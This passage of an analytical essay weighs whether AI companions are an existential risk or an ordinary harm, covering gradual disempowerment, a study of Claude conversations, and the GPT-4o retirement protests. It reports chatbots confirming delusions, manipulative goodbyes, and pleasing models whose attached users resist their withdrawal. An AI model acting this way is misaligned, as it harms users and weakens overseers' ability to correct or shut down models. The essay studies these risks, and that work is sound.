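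Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Manipulation by AI has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. AI assistants serve as "social companions" in this world, but companionship plays no particular part in its collapse.

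The story makes the mechanism easy to follow, but it is weakest at the end. Kasirzadeh describes a terrible breakdown that she says could be irreversible, without explaining what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is much stronger evidence that a shock can spread quickly than that the damage would be permanent. The trigger is also not modest, since simultaneous attacks on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society.

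The idea of a slow catastrophe predates the two labels. Bostrom included "whimpers" among existential risks, in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what is valuable. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, but for climate change he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. Both pathways can therefore lead to an outcome that meets the three tests.

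### Why almost any social problem could seem to count

If small harms can add up to an existential risk, it is hard to say which harms to exclude. Loneliness erodes trust, distrust weakens governments, and a weak government may mishandle a pandemic. A similar chain could start with gambling or bad schools. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) connects Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to impaired learning and declining shared prosperity, which could feed polarisation and, through further effects, lead to "catastrophic transitions". Polarisation does damage, but societies have often recovered from it.

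The way to keep the category useful is to ask for a specific causal chain that ends in an unrecoverable state. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, and she calls for formal methods of mapping such chains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what one might look like when nobody dies:

1. People transfer important decisions to AI systems.
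2. Their own influence over those decisions erodes.
3. They lose every realistic means of getting it back.
4. The loss becomes permanent.

Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that people are delegating decisions does not establish the third step, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems, or change the institutions that use them.

A long chain can also be much less probable than it feels. If each of four steps has a 30% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a probability of $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. A 0.8% chance of extinction would still be alarming, and other chains might lead there too. Estimating each step separately at least lets people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

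*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for harms that develop through repeated use, and treats them as a separate concern from existential threats. In its imagined example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply is acceptable by itself, but over many sessions the replies could harm that person by making any other explanation harder to consider. Evidence for this kind of accumulation is therefore not evidence for the existential kind that Kasirzadeh describes.

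### Nuclear war and an opioid epidemic

A full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably meet the test of scope, since its effects on the climate and food supply could reach everyone. Severity and permanence are less certain. Bostrom thought in 2002 that such a war might destroy civilisation for good, partly because survivors would lack the easily mined coal, oil and ores that their ancestors used. In 2013 he wrote that one might expect people to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't. He did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk, however many people it killed.

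Nuclear war carries existential risk even if most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes. The probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is the probability of war multiplied by the probability that humanity would never recover from it. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If the chance of never recovering was 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the existential risk was about 1.7% by his lower estimate.

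An opioid epidemic is clearly not an existential risk. The one in North America has killed hundreds of thousands of people, and, as in the worst fears about AI companions, companies profited from a product that many users could not give up. But it is regional, and even a worldwide epidemic would leave most people alive and able to respond. Doctors can prescribe less, addiction is treatable, and naloxone can reverse an overdose. The deaths are irreversible and a country might need decades to recover, but humanity would still have a future.

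### The contented world and the experience machine

In one hypothetical future, AI systems run the economy and nobody goes hungry. Most people prefer simulated friends and partners to human ones. They are happy, and no one forced them into this life. They have also stopped arguing about where their society should go, and the AI systems decide that for them.

The best-known thought experiment about such a trade is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that human beings did not make.

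If he is right, happiness is not all that matters, and a contented world could have lost a great deal. But the comparison is limited, because people in the contented world know their companions are simulated and can still walk about and talk to whomever they like. People may also be reluctant to enter the machine partly because they prefer the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay.

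How severe the loss is depends on what counts as human potential. The contented world may have realised that potential rather well if it consists of pleasant experience, but could have lost most of it if it includes friendship between people, discovery and self-government. Bostrom's 2013 classification also counts it as "permanent stagnation" if humanity never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that it could achieve, however cheerful everyone is. If machines continued the research, the contented world would avoid that category, but someone would have to judge whether it was a "flawed realisation" of what humanity could have been. Bostrom acknowledges that this is partly a question of values. Ord includes "desired dystopias", bad worlds that people want, among the possible existential catastrophes.

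Some critics think such judgements give too much power to one view of the good. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of value instead of by extinction. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* points out that, under such a definition, it could oddly count as an existential catastrophe if everyone came to believe that adding more happy people does not in itself make the world better.

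Another of Bostrom's suggestions avoids much of this dispute. He argues that humanity should preserve its ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly, because people may be wrong about what is valuable. On this view, the contented world is in danger even if its inhabitants are right to be happy, because they could no longer correct their mistake if they were wrong.

That makes permanence the central issue. Users of Nozick's machine come out every two years to choose their next experiences. If people in the contented world could also reconsider, and some communities still knew how to govern themselves, their condition would be temporary, even if it lasted a long time. It would be permanent if the machines would not give up control. The difficult case is one where people could take back control, but their companions have shaped them so thoroughly that they never want to.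 On Greaves's approach, the possibility of taking back control counts for little if hardly anyone will ever act on it.

### Being an existential risk and contributing to one

Someone who calls companions an existential risk may mean that they could cause a permanent loss by themselves, as in the contented world, or that they would make some other catastrophe more likely. Ord calls the second kind of threat an existential risk factor, which EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. His leading example is great-power war. Most such wars would not end humanity, but they make the use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he thinks great-power wars effectively account for more than a percentage point of existential risk over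 the next century.

Under Greaves's formula, a technology can be an important risk factor without coming close to being an existential catastrophe itself. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, and that its future is worth 100 without one and 0 with one, so the expected value is 90. If a new technology raises the chance to 12%, the expected value falls to 88, a loss of about 2%. Preventing that loss would be very valuable, but the technology would have to raise the chance above 55% to count as an existential catastrophe, even with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

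AI can be a risk factor without being especially advanced. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposes that existing systems could magnify other existential risks through their effects on power and information security. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, too, each disruption is a contributing factor, and the existential risk comes from their combined effect. Companions could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe without being able to cause one alone.

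This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it can become empty, because nearly everything people do slightly raises or lowers the odds of catastrophe. In Greaves's example, helping someone across the road might, through an unforeseeable chain of events, lead to a global dictatorship a century later. To be useful, a claim that companions are a risk factor has to name the catastrophe they make more likely, explain how, and give some idea of how much they add to the risk.

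## The argument that companions could contribute to an existential catastrophe

The most developed argument linking AI companions to existential catastrophe is part of a larger argument about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with machines because each of them gained by it, until people could no longer change course. The researchers also made the case at a leading machine learning conference in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper, which defends a view and need not report an experiment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi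 Mowshowitz writes that he had been trying to make a version of this argument for some time and that he knows of no good solution.

Companions have only a supporting part in it. In the milder of the paper's two cultural scenarios, AI systems serve as people's colleagues, advisers, romantic partners and therapists, and Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people who live this way would be far less able to steer their own culture. With companions moved to the centre, the strongest version of the argument goes like this:

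1. Culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because ideas and customs needed living people to spread them.
2. AI can create and spread culture without people, which removes that limit.
3. AI offers affection and patience that many people can't get from each other, so people have a strong reason to adopt companions and companies have a strong reason to sell them.
4. People who are attached to AI systems, and who learn about the world through them, become less able to steer culture and politics.
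5. AI also replaces people in the economy and the state, and a loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others.
6. Eventually people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

An outcome like this would meet the tests of scope, severity and permanence. It resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, but it needs no final shock.

### Why culture has needed people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people. A harmful ideology can spread by frightening or coercing people, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, it tends to disappear with them.

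An ideology that AI systems could write, pass on and act on would not have this limit. The paper's early example of culture passing between AI systems is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that a pattern can move from one model to another, but people did much of the spreading because they found the character fascinating.

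One could object that the need for human hosts never protected people very well, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human societies have done abhorrent things, but they argue that even the worst ideology needed enough surviving followers to keep it going. Tom Davidson, who criticises their paper at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees about this.

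But Davidson thinks another limit would remain. Even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, producers will have to please people as long as people still have most of the money. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Learning from other people's mistakes works best for harms that are easy to see. If a man loses his job because he can't stop chatting with a companion, his friends can learn from his example. Someone who is happy with an AI partner and successful at work gives them no warning, even if millions of similar choices leave AI systems with most of the influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. A population that has grown up with AI companions may not regard a life spent mostly with them as a failure.

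### Why people would adopt companions

Kulveit and colleagues write that the average person lacks easy access to "limitless affection, patience, and understanding" from other people, and that AI can readily supply it. They expect adoption to lead to more adoption, because avoiding AI becomes harder once much of social life depends on it. They say people also lack cultural antibodies, meaning the caution that societies learn from experience. People took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and convincing artificial partners are much newer.

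The evidence for such a strong pull is mixed so far. Companions relieve loneliness for a short time, but only about one in twenty American adults uses a chatbot for company. In the month-long British trial, the appeal of warm chatbots declined even as attachment grew.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster with almost no resistance. He draws on reactance theory, which holds that people try to restore their freedom when they feel it is threatened. Companions could therefore produce two opposing camps, people who defend AI because they are attached to it and people who reject it as controlling. He adds that there is not yet conclusive evidence that AI replaces human relationships in the long term.

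A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't require everyone to adopt a companion, and that today's products are a poor guide to those of 2040. Both points are reasonable, but the second makes this premise a forecast about future products, which current rates of use can't confirm or refute.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Whether private attachment leads to a loss of public influence is harder to study. The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a researcher at Anthropic. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

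The researchers count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to get where they want to go.

They applied this definition to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. On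 a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic found them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The potential for harm was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% there were signs that they had acted against their values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted.

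Severe attachment, in which a person's identity is bound up with the AI, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. The stronger the attachment, the more often the researchers found disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm, though the study can't show that attachment causes either. The users were mostly attached to Claude itself, not to a character they had asked it to play, and they most often used it as a substitute therapist. They actively asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude usually supplied them.

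These rates are per conversation. If every user ran the same risk, someone who had 100 conversations a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But if the same troubled people have many of these conversations, the share of users affected could be much smaller. The study examined each conversation separately, so it doesn't show how the risk is spread across users. It also covers only Claude, whose users may differ from those of a companion app.

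In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the reason. Claude may have changed, different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Unlike people who regretted what they had done, those who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. This result supports the larger argument, because a society could not rely on such users to complain.

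Even so, personal disempowerment differs from the societal kind. A woman could see the world clearly and live by her own values, yet have no influence because machines do all the work that once gave her bargaining power. A country with many deluded citizens could still hold elections that change its government. Sharma and colleagues say the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could occur with or without much personal disempowerment, but they do suggest a link. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI subtly distorts what the teams produce, then more and more important work will depart from human values.

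Individual distortions also need to lean the same way to add up. Suppose that chatbots change the votes of a million people. If each person is equally likely to move towards either of two parties, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by about 1,000 votes. If 51% move one way and 49% the other, the expected shift is 20,000. A few widely used models could produce such a shared tilt, while a million different friends would not. But the study did not measure political direction, and the false beliefs it describes were often about an ex-partner's feelings or a personal conspiracy, which differ from one user to the next.

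### How losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect the damage to spread because societies usually correct one system with another. For example, if AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their people. Culture could make matters worse if people who are fond of their AI systems vote for politicians who want to give those systems more authority.

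Reinforcement alone does not mean that the losses run out of control. Suppose that each point of influence lost in one system leads, through the others, to a further loss of $k$ points. The total loss is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{if } k < 1.$$

At $k = 0.5$, an initial loss of one point grows to two and stops. The loss grows without limit only if $k$ is 1 or more. Nobody has measured anything like $k$ for a whole society, and $k need not stay constant.

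Jedlička's main criticism is that the paper includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that slows them down, such as protest, regulation and conflict. People have often organised against technology that threatened their livelihoods, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck for rules on AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to follow the same path. Including this slowing feedback in the model would mean that $k$ falls as the losses become more painful.

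Defenders of the argument reply that resistance has worked because economies and governments needed the people who resisted. Strikers are less of a threat to a company that can run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police to be able to predict and stop unrest. The machine-breakers are a weak example for the critics, since Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also does not think that conflict guarantees a good outcome, and he accepts that humanity could still lose control permanently.

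Davidson disputes the economic part of the argument. He argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own companies and land, and AI can invest on their behalf. He therefore expects extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials holding most of the power. He finds it hard to see how those few would also lose control unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their owners did not want. He guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

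If he is right, most people could still permanently lose their influence, but to other people. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends largely on what the new rulers did and whether anyone could ever replace them.

### Falling birth rates

A separate argument is that people who are satisfied with artificial partners will have fewer children. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues makes no claim about birth rates. Liberty Vittert, a professor of data science, made this argument about young American men in a 2023 opinion piece for *The Hill*, but she feared economic damage, not extinction. Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells AI companions, predicted in 2025 that they would raise the birth rate.

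There is little evidence for either prediction. Birth rates began to fall long before companions existed. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have a little over two now. South Korea's rate had already fallen to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, when few people had used a modern chatbot for long.

Romantic use of AI is also too rare to have lowered the birth rate much. In the Elon University survey, roughly 2% of American adults who use the internet reported it. Even if all of them had given up having children because of it, which is very unlikely, and would otherwise have had families of average size, a birth rate of 1.60 children per woman would have fallen only to about 1.57. The effect could grow if companions became much more popular among young adults, but some users would have stayed single anyway, and others might gain confidence and find a partner.

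Even a steep population decline is very different from extinction. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If the whole world had South Korea's rate of 0.72, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become fewer than 10,000 after 13 generations, or almost 400 years. Every country would have to keep that rate throughout, and groups that preferred larger families would have to fail to grow. People could reverse the trend at any point by having more children.

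A shrinking population might still contribute to gradual disempowerment, because countries short of workers have more reason to automate. The danger would then come from the automation, and companions would be one small cause of the shortage among many.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Users who are attached to an AI could also make it more dangerous by opposing attempts to withdraw or correct it. This could matter much sooner than a slow change in culture would. If a model turned out to be unsafe, even a short delay in removing it could be serious.

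OpenAI faced this kind of opposition when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and begged for the option to use the old model again. Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around it, with some posts expressing both. Many people also objected to how OpenAI had made the change, because they had paid for a choice of models and lost it without notice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than other users.

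The dispute went on for months. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. This also became part of the dispute. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in a since-deleted post that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

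Some people see users' attachment to AI companions as a safety problem in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model planning it, because users will want to keep a chatbot trained to please them, and a company that wants to keep its customers will listen to them.

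OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested its removal, then retired it about six months after first removing it. The case shows that attached users can get a company to reverse a decision, but not that they can stop a company that is determined to act. The users also didn't believe they were defending something dangerous to everyone. Many people who would fight to keep a comforting chatbot might give it up if it were helping to attack power stations. The protest is therefore weak evidence for the empathic shutdown problem that Knox and colleagues describe.

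OpenAI was able to retire GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and there is no way to recall them all. People's attachment to the model would then give them a reason to keep running it after its developer had tried to withdraw it.

The protesters petitioned, argued about their rights and won a concession, so they do not fit the picture of companion users as too contented to take part in politics. But they were campaigning to keep an AI system in their lives, much as Jedlička expects of his AI loyalists.

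### Whether people could regain control

The argument depends most on the premise that people would lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. Without it, the argument describes a bad period that later generations could end. The case for this premise mainly concerns the economy and the state. People have been able to strike, withhold taxes, refuse orders and rebel, and these actions work because someone needs their labour, money or obedience. If AI supplied all three, people might keep the right to vote but have no means of enforcing the result. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone.

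Davidson replies that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI systems far more capable than today's. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have a very strong reason to cooperate if they could see they were about to lose control. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because any country or company that holds back may lose out to rivals that don't.

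Companions have little to do with this disagreement, since workers would lose their bargaining power to automation even if nobody befriended a chatbot. But companions might change whether people want their influence back. Davidson describes such a future when he tries to construct the best case for a view he mostly rejects. In it, companies sell assistants that flatter their users and are subtly addictive. Customers come to prefer assistants that play down the loss of human control, and the people who want to hear the truth become a shrinking minority. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

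Companions would have to keep most people indifferent to their own loss of power, in rival countries and over several generations, to make the loss permanent in this way. Some findings point in that direction, such as the attachment that grew over a month in the British trial and the Claude users who went on approving of conversations that had misled them. These findings fall far short of showing lasting indifference in a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and deep people's relationships with AI become, which could show whether attachment is spreading. Researchers would also have to ask whether attached users still object when AI systems take decisions away from them.

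## The argument that companion harms are ordinary harms

Someone who thinks companions cause only ordinary harms can accept nearly everything that studies have found about attachment, sycophancy and delusions. "Ordinary" does not mean minor here. It means that the harms resemble those of gambling, alcohol or unsafe cars, which can ruin lives without threatening humanity's future. The argument has four premises:

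1. The harms fall on particular people and vary widely between them.
2. They are visible enough for people to notice and correct them.
3. Societies already have tools for such products: liability, consumer protection, design standards, treatment and changing norms.
4. Nobody has demonstrated a mechanism that would make the damage permanent for humanity.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that companions can't damage humanity permanently. If that is true, their harms are ordinary even when millions suffer and governments respond badly, as with opioids. But nobody can prove that companions have no way to cause permanent damage. The other premises matter because they give reasons to expect that people would step in before the damage became permanent.

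The claim that the harms are uneven has good support. The month-long British trial found almost no average effect of warmth on mental health, while a small minority of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in any given week. Robert Mahari, who studies AI and law, told Lawfare that it would be unfair to call sycophancy a problem that will affect everyone. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) describes a British survey of 750 people in which about one in 50 said they had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person.

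Harm that affects users unevenly can still endanger everyone. For example, a minority of strongly attached users could delay the withdrawal of an unsafe model. A permanent loss is less likely when harm is uneven, because people who are doing well can notice those who aren't, but it is still possible.

### Seduction and subversion

Mahari and his co-author Pat Pataranutaporn, both then at the MIT Media Lab, gave the best-known statement of the contrast behind this view. They wrote in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* (2024) that public concern about AI overemphasises "harms arising from subversion rather than seduction". Subversion means AI systems escaping human control, and seduction means people willingly giving them their time and affection.

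The essay fits the ordinary-harm view only loosely. It distinguishes the risks of companions from both doomsday scenarios and familiar near-term harms such as misinformation and biased loan decisions, calling them "a different, but no less urgent, class". It does not rule out permanent damage, but it proposes remedies that a government might use against gambling or junk food.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggest a tax on engagement with AI, which could pay for parks and art centres where people meet. The tax would have to measure something other than time, which is a poor guide to dependence. They also suggest building safeguards into the product, much as toymakers prevent choking by making toys too large for an infant's mouth. Their third suggestion is rules that adapt to the user, so that a companion could become more flirtatious if the user wanted this and showed no signs of isolation or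 addiction. They recognise that this raises a privacy problem, because the company would have to monitor its customers' mental state.

They also see a problem of principle. A liberal society doesn't outlaw adultery, and they think whom or what people love is none of the government's business. Rules could also punish people who have no other companionship, or drive providers to countries with laxer laws.

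Jamie Bernardi's essay *Friends for sale* (2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, focuses more on the business model. In the introduction, which Hoocup's *Related Articles* reproduces, Bernardi compares companion companies to social media companies, which usually offer people "what they can't resist more than what they need". Bernardi worries that people who get used to idealised conversations may lose some of their capacity for human connection, and that sycophancy may have "systemic effects on societal cohesion". A less cohesive society would be worse for everyone in it, including people who never use a companion. This loss of cohesion would be an existential catastrophe only if the society also lost the ability to recover.

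### Companions in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a review of evidence by independent experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its treatment of companions has changed quickly. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), had no chapter on companions or human autonomy. Its chapters on systemic risks covered jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

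Nine months later, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) gave companions their own heading in an *International AI Safety Report* update. They mentioned possible benefits for loneliness and depression alongside emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm, and judged that the risks "likely vary by user group, use case, and software design".

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), discusses companions in a chapter on risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic risks. Loss of control over AI has a separate chapter. The experts call the evidence on companions mixed, since some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence while others find relief or no measurable effect. They also consider whether damage to individuals' autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until it crossed a threshold, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's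 accumulative pathway. They conclude that such possibilities "currently remain highly speculative".

This supports the ordinary-harm view, but less firmly than it may seem. The experts add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects, so the failure to find a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. The move from no chapter to a place among the systemic risks is only weak evidence against that view, because it partly reflects how popular companions have become, and popularity alone doesn't make a product more dangerous to each user.

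### What the existing tools can reach

Lawyers have begun to apply product defect law to companions. *Addictive by Design* (Steigman, 2026) describes a proposal by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to treat harmful algorithms as design defects. In much of the United States, someone who sues over a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Such an alternative exists for manipulative goodbyes. Freire and colleagues point out that one companion app, Flourish, did not use these tactics, which indicates that manipulation is a design choice, not an unavoidable part of companionship.

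Liability works less well where nobody can identify the defect. A lawyer can show a court the message in which a chatbot told a user not to leave, but proving that two years of pleasant conversation caused a man to stop seeing his friends is much harder. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a US law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *Intimacy on Autopilot* argues that this protection should not cover chatbots, because the model itself creates the replies.

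The same article objects that many of the harms "cannot be undone", so acting afterward is too late. This is a strong argument for prevention, since no compensation can make up for a suicide. But the premise about permanence concerns whether humanity can recover, not whether each victim can.

Public health offers tools that do not depend on a lawsuit. In *From Bans to Recalls*, presented by Brookings (2026), a US think tank, Gaia Bernstein proposes a public health framework for companion bots. Recalling a chatbot would be easier than recalling a car, provided the company runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days.

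Lawmakers have noticed the harms, but existing law has gaps. US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute tested UK law against four imagined cases of harm from AI assistants and found significant gaps in all four. In one case, a companion gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views. Bennett School finds a similar problem in the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data, such as facial expressions, but not what a person types.

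Some rules may also have little effect. California's companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. But many people attached to a companion already know this. One Reddit user quoted in the Bennett School article had no doubts about "the reality of my relationship with her".

Adults also disagree about what counts as a harm. At a Stanford workshop that researchers organised with Anthropic, participants were divided over how much emotional intimacy a companion should encourage and how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between adults and chatbots. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, presents companionship as a technology with benefits and dangers, whose net effect is still unknown. Even a society with every tool it needs to correct harms may not use them if its members can't agree on what to correct.

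### How long it took to correct tobacco

The history of smoking shows how slow correction can be even when the evidence is strong. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men in London hospitals who had lung cancer with 649 men who had other diseases. Only two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results in the United States that year.

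Tobacco companies responded to the research in 1954 with a newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement", which questioned the evidence and promised more studies. American cigarette consumption per adult kept rising until 1963. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and Congress passed a law in 1965 requiring warning labels. About 42% of American adults smoked that year. The share fell to 21% by 2005 and was about 11% in 2023.

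The smoking rate took 40 years to halve, reaching that level 55 years after the 1950 studies. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964, an average of about 400,000 a year. Worldwide, tobacco killed around 100 million people in the twentieth century and still kills more than seven million a year.

These figures refute any version of the ordinary-harm argument that assumes quick correction. The harm from smoking was visible, the evidence was strong and suitable tools existed, but correction was slow because many smokers were addicted and a rich industry defended its product. Even so, smoking did not come close to being an existential catastrophe. People could still learn that it was dangerous, pass laws and quit, and eventually many did. Someone who holds the ordinary-harm view should therefore claim only that societies can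 correct such harms, not that they will do so in time to save most of the victims.

Companions are easier to change than cigarettes, which also makes them harder to study. A developer can change a chatbot overnight for every user, whereas no company could remove the tar from cigarettes it had already sold. But the version of a chatbot that researchers tested may be gone before they publish. Lawmakers have also moved faster on chatbots. States were passing chatbot laws less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, while the first federal warning label for cigarettes came 15 years after the studies of 1950.

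The harms of companions are also harder to detect. Lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked, so the effect of smoking stood out, while loneliness is common even among people who don't use chatbots. If a companion raised the share of its users who are lonely from 20% to 21%, a trial would need about 26,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The British trial had 2,028 people in total. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean eight million more lonely people.

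The most important difference between companions and cigarettes is that companions talk to their users, including about politics, other people and themselves. Nicotine made it hard for smokers to quit, but it did not change their opinion of cigarette taxes, and some smokers voted for restrictions on a habit they disliked. If a companion also weakened its users' wish to regulate it, it would be undermining their ability to correct the harm. The tobacco industry could do that only through advertising and lobbying. The history of tobacco therefore offers little reassurance about the mechanism that matters most in the argument from gradual disempowerment.

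### Whether social media is a counterexample

Social media is a closer comparison, because it too adapts to users and earns money from their attention. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and 20 years later researchers still disagree about how much harm such platforms do, including to teenagers' mental health. Governments have only recently started to impose strict limits.

If the harms are large, societies have failed to correct them for two decades, and the delay has done serious damage. But if they are small for most people, as some researchers think, there was less to correct and the caution was reasonable. Until there is more agreement on the size of the problem, the record can't show whether societies correct harms of this kind. It is evidence against the premise that such harms are easy to see, because billions of people used these products for years and researchers studied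 them intensively without settling the main questions.

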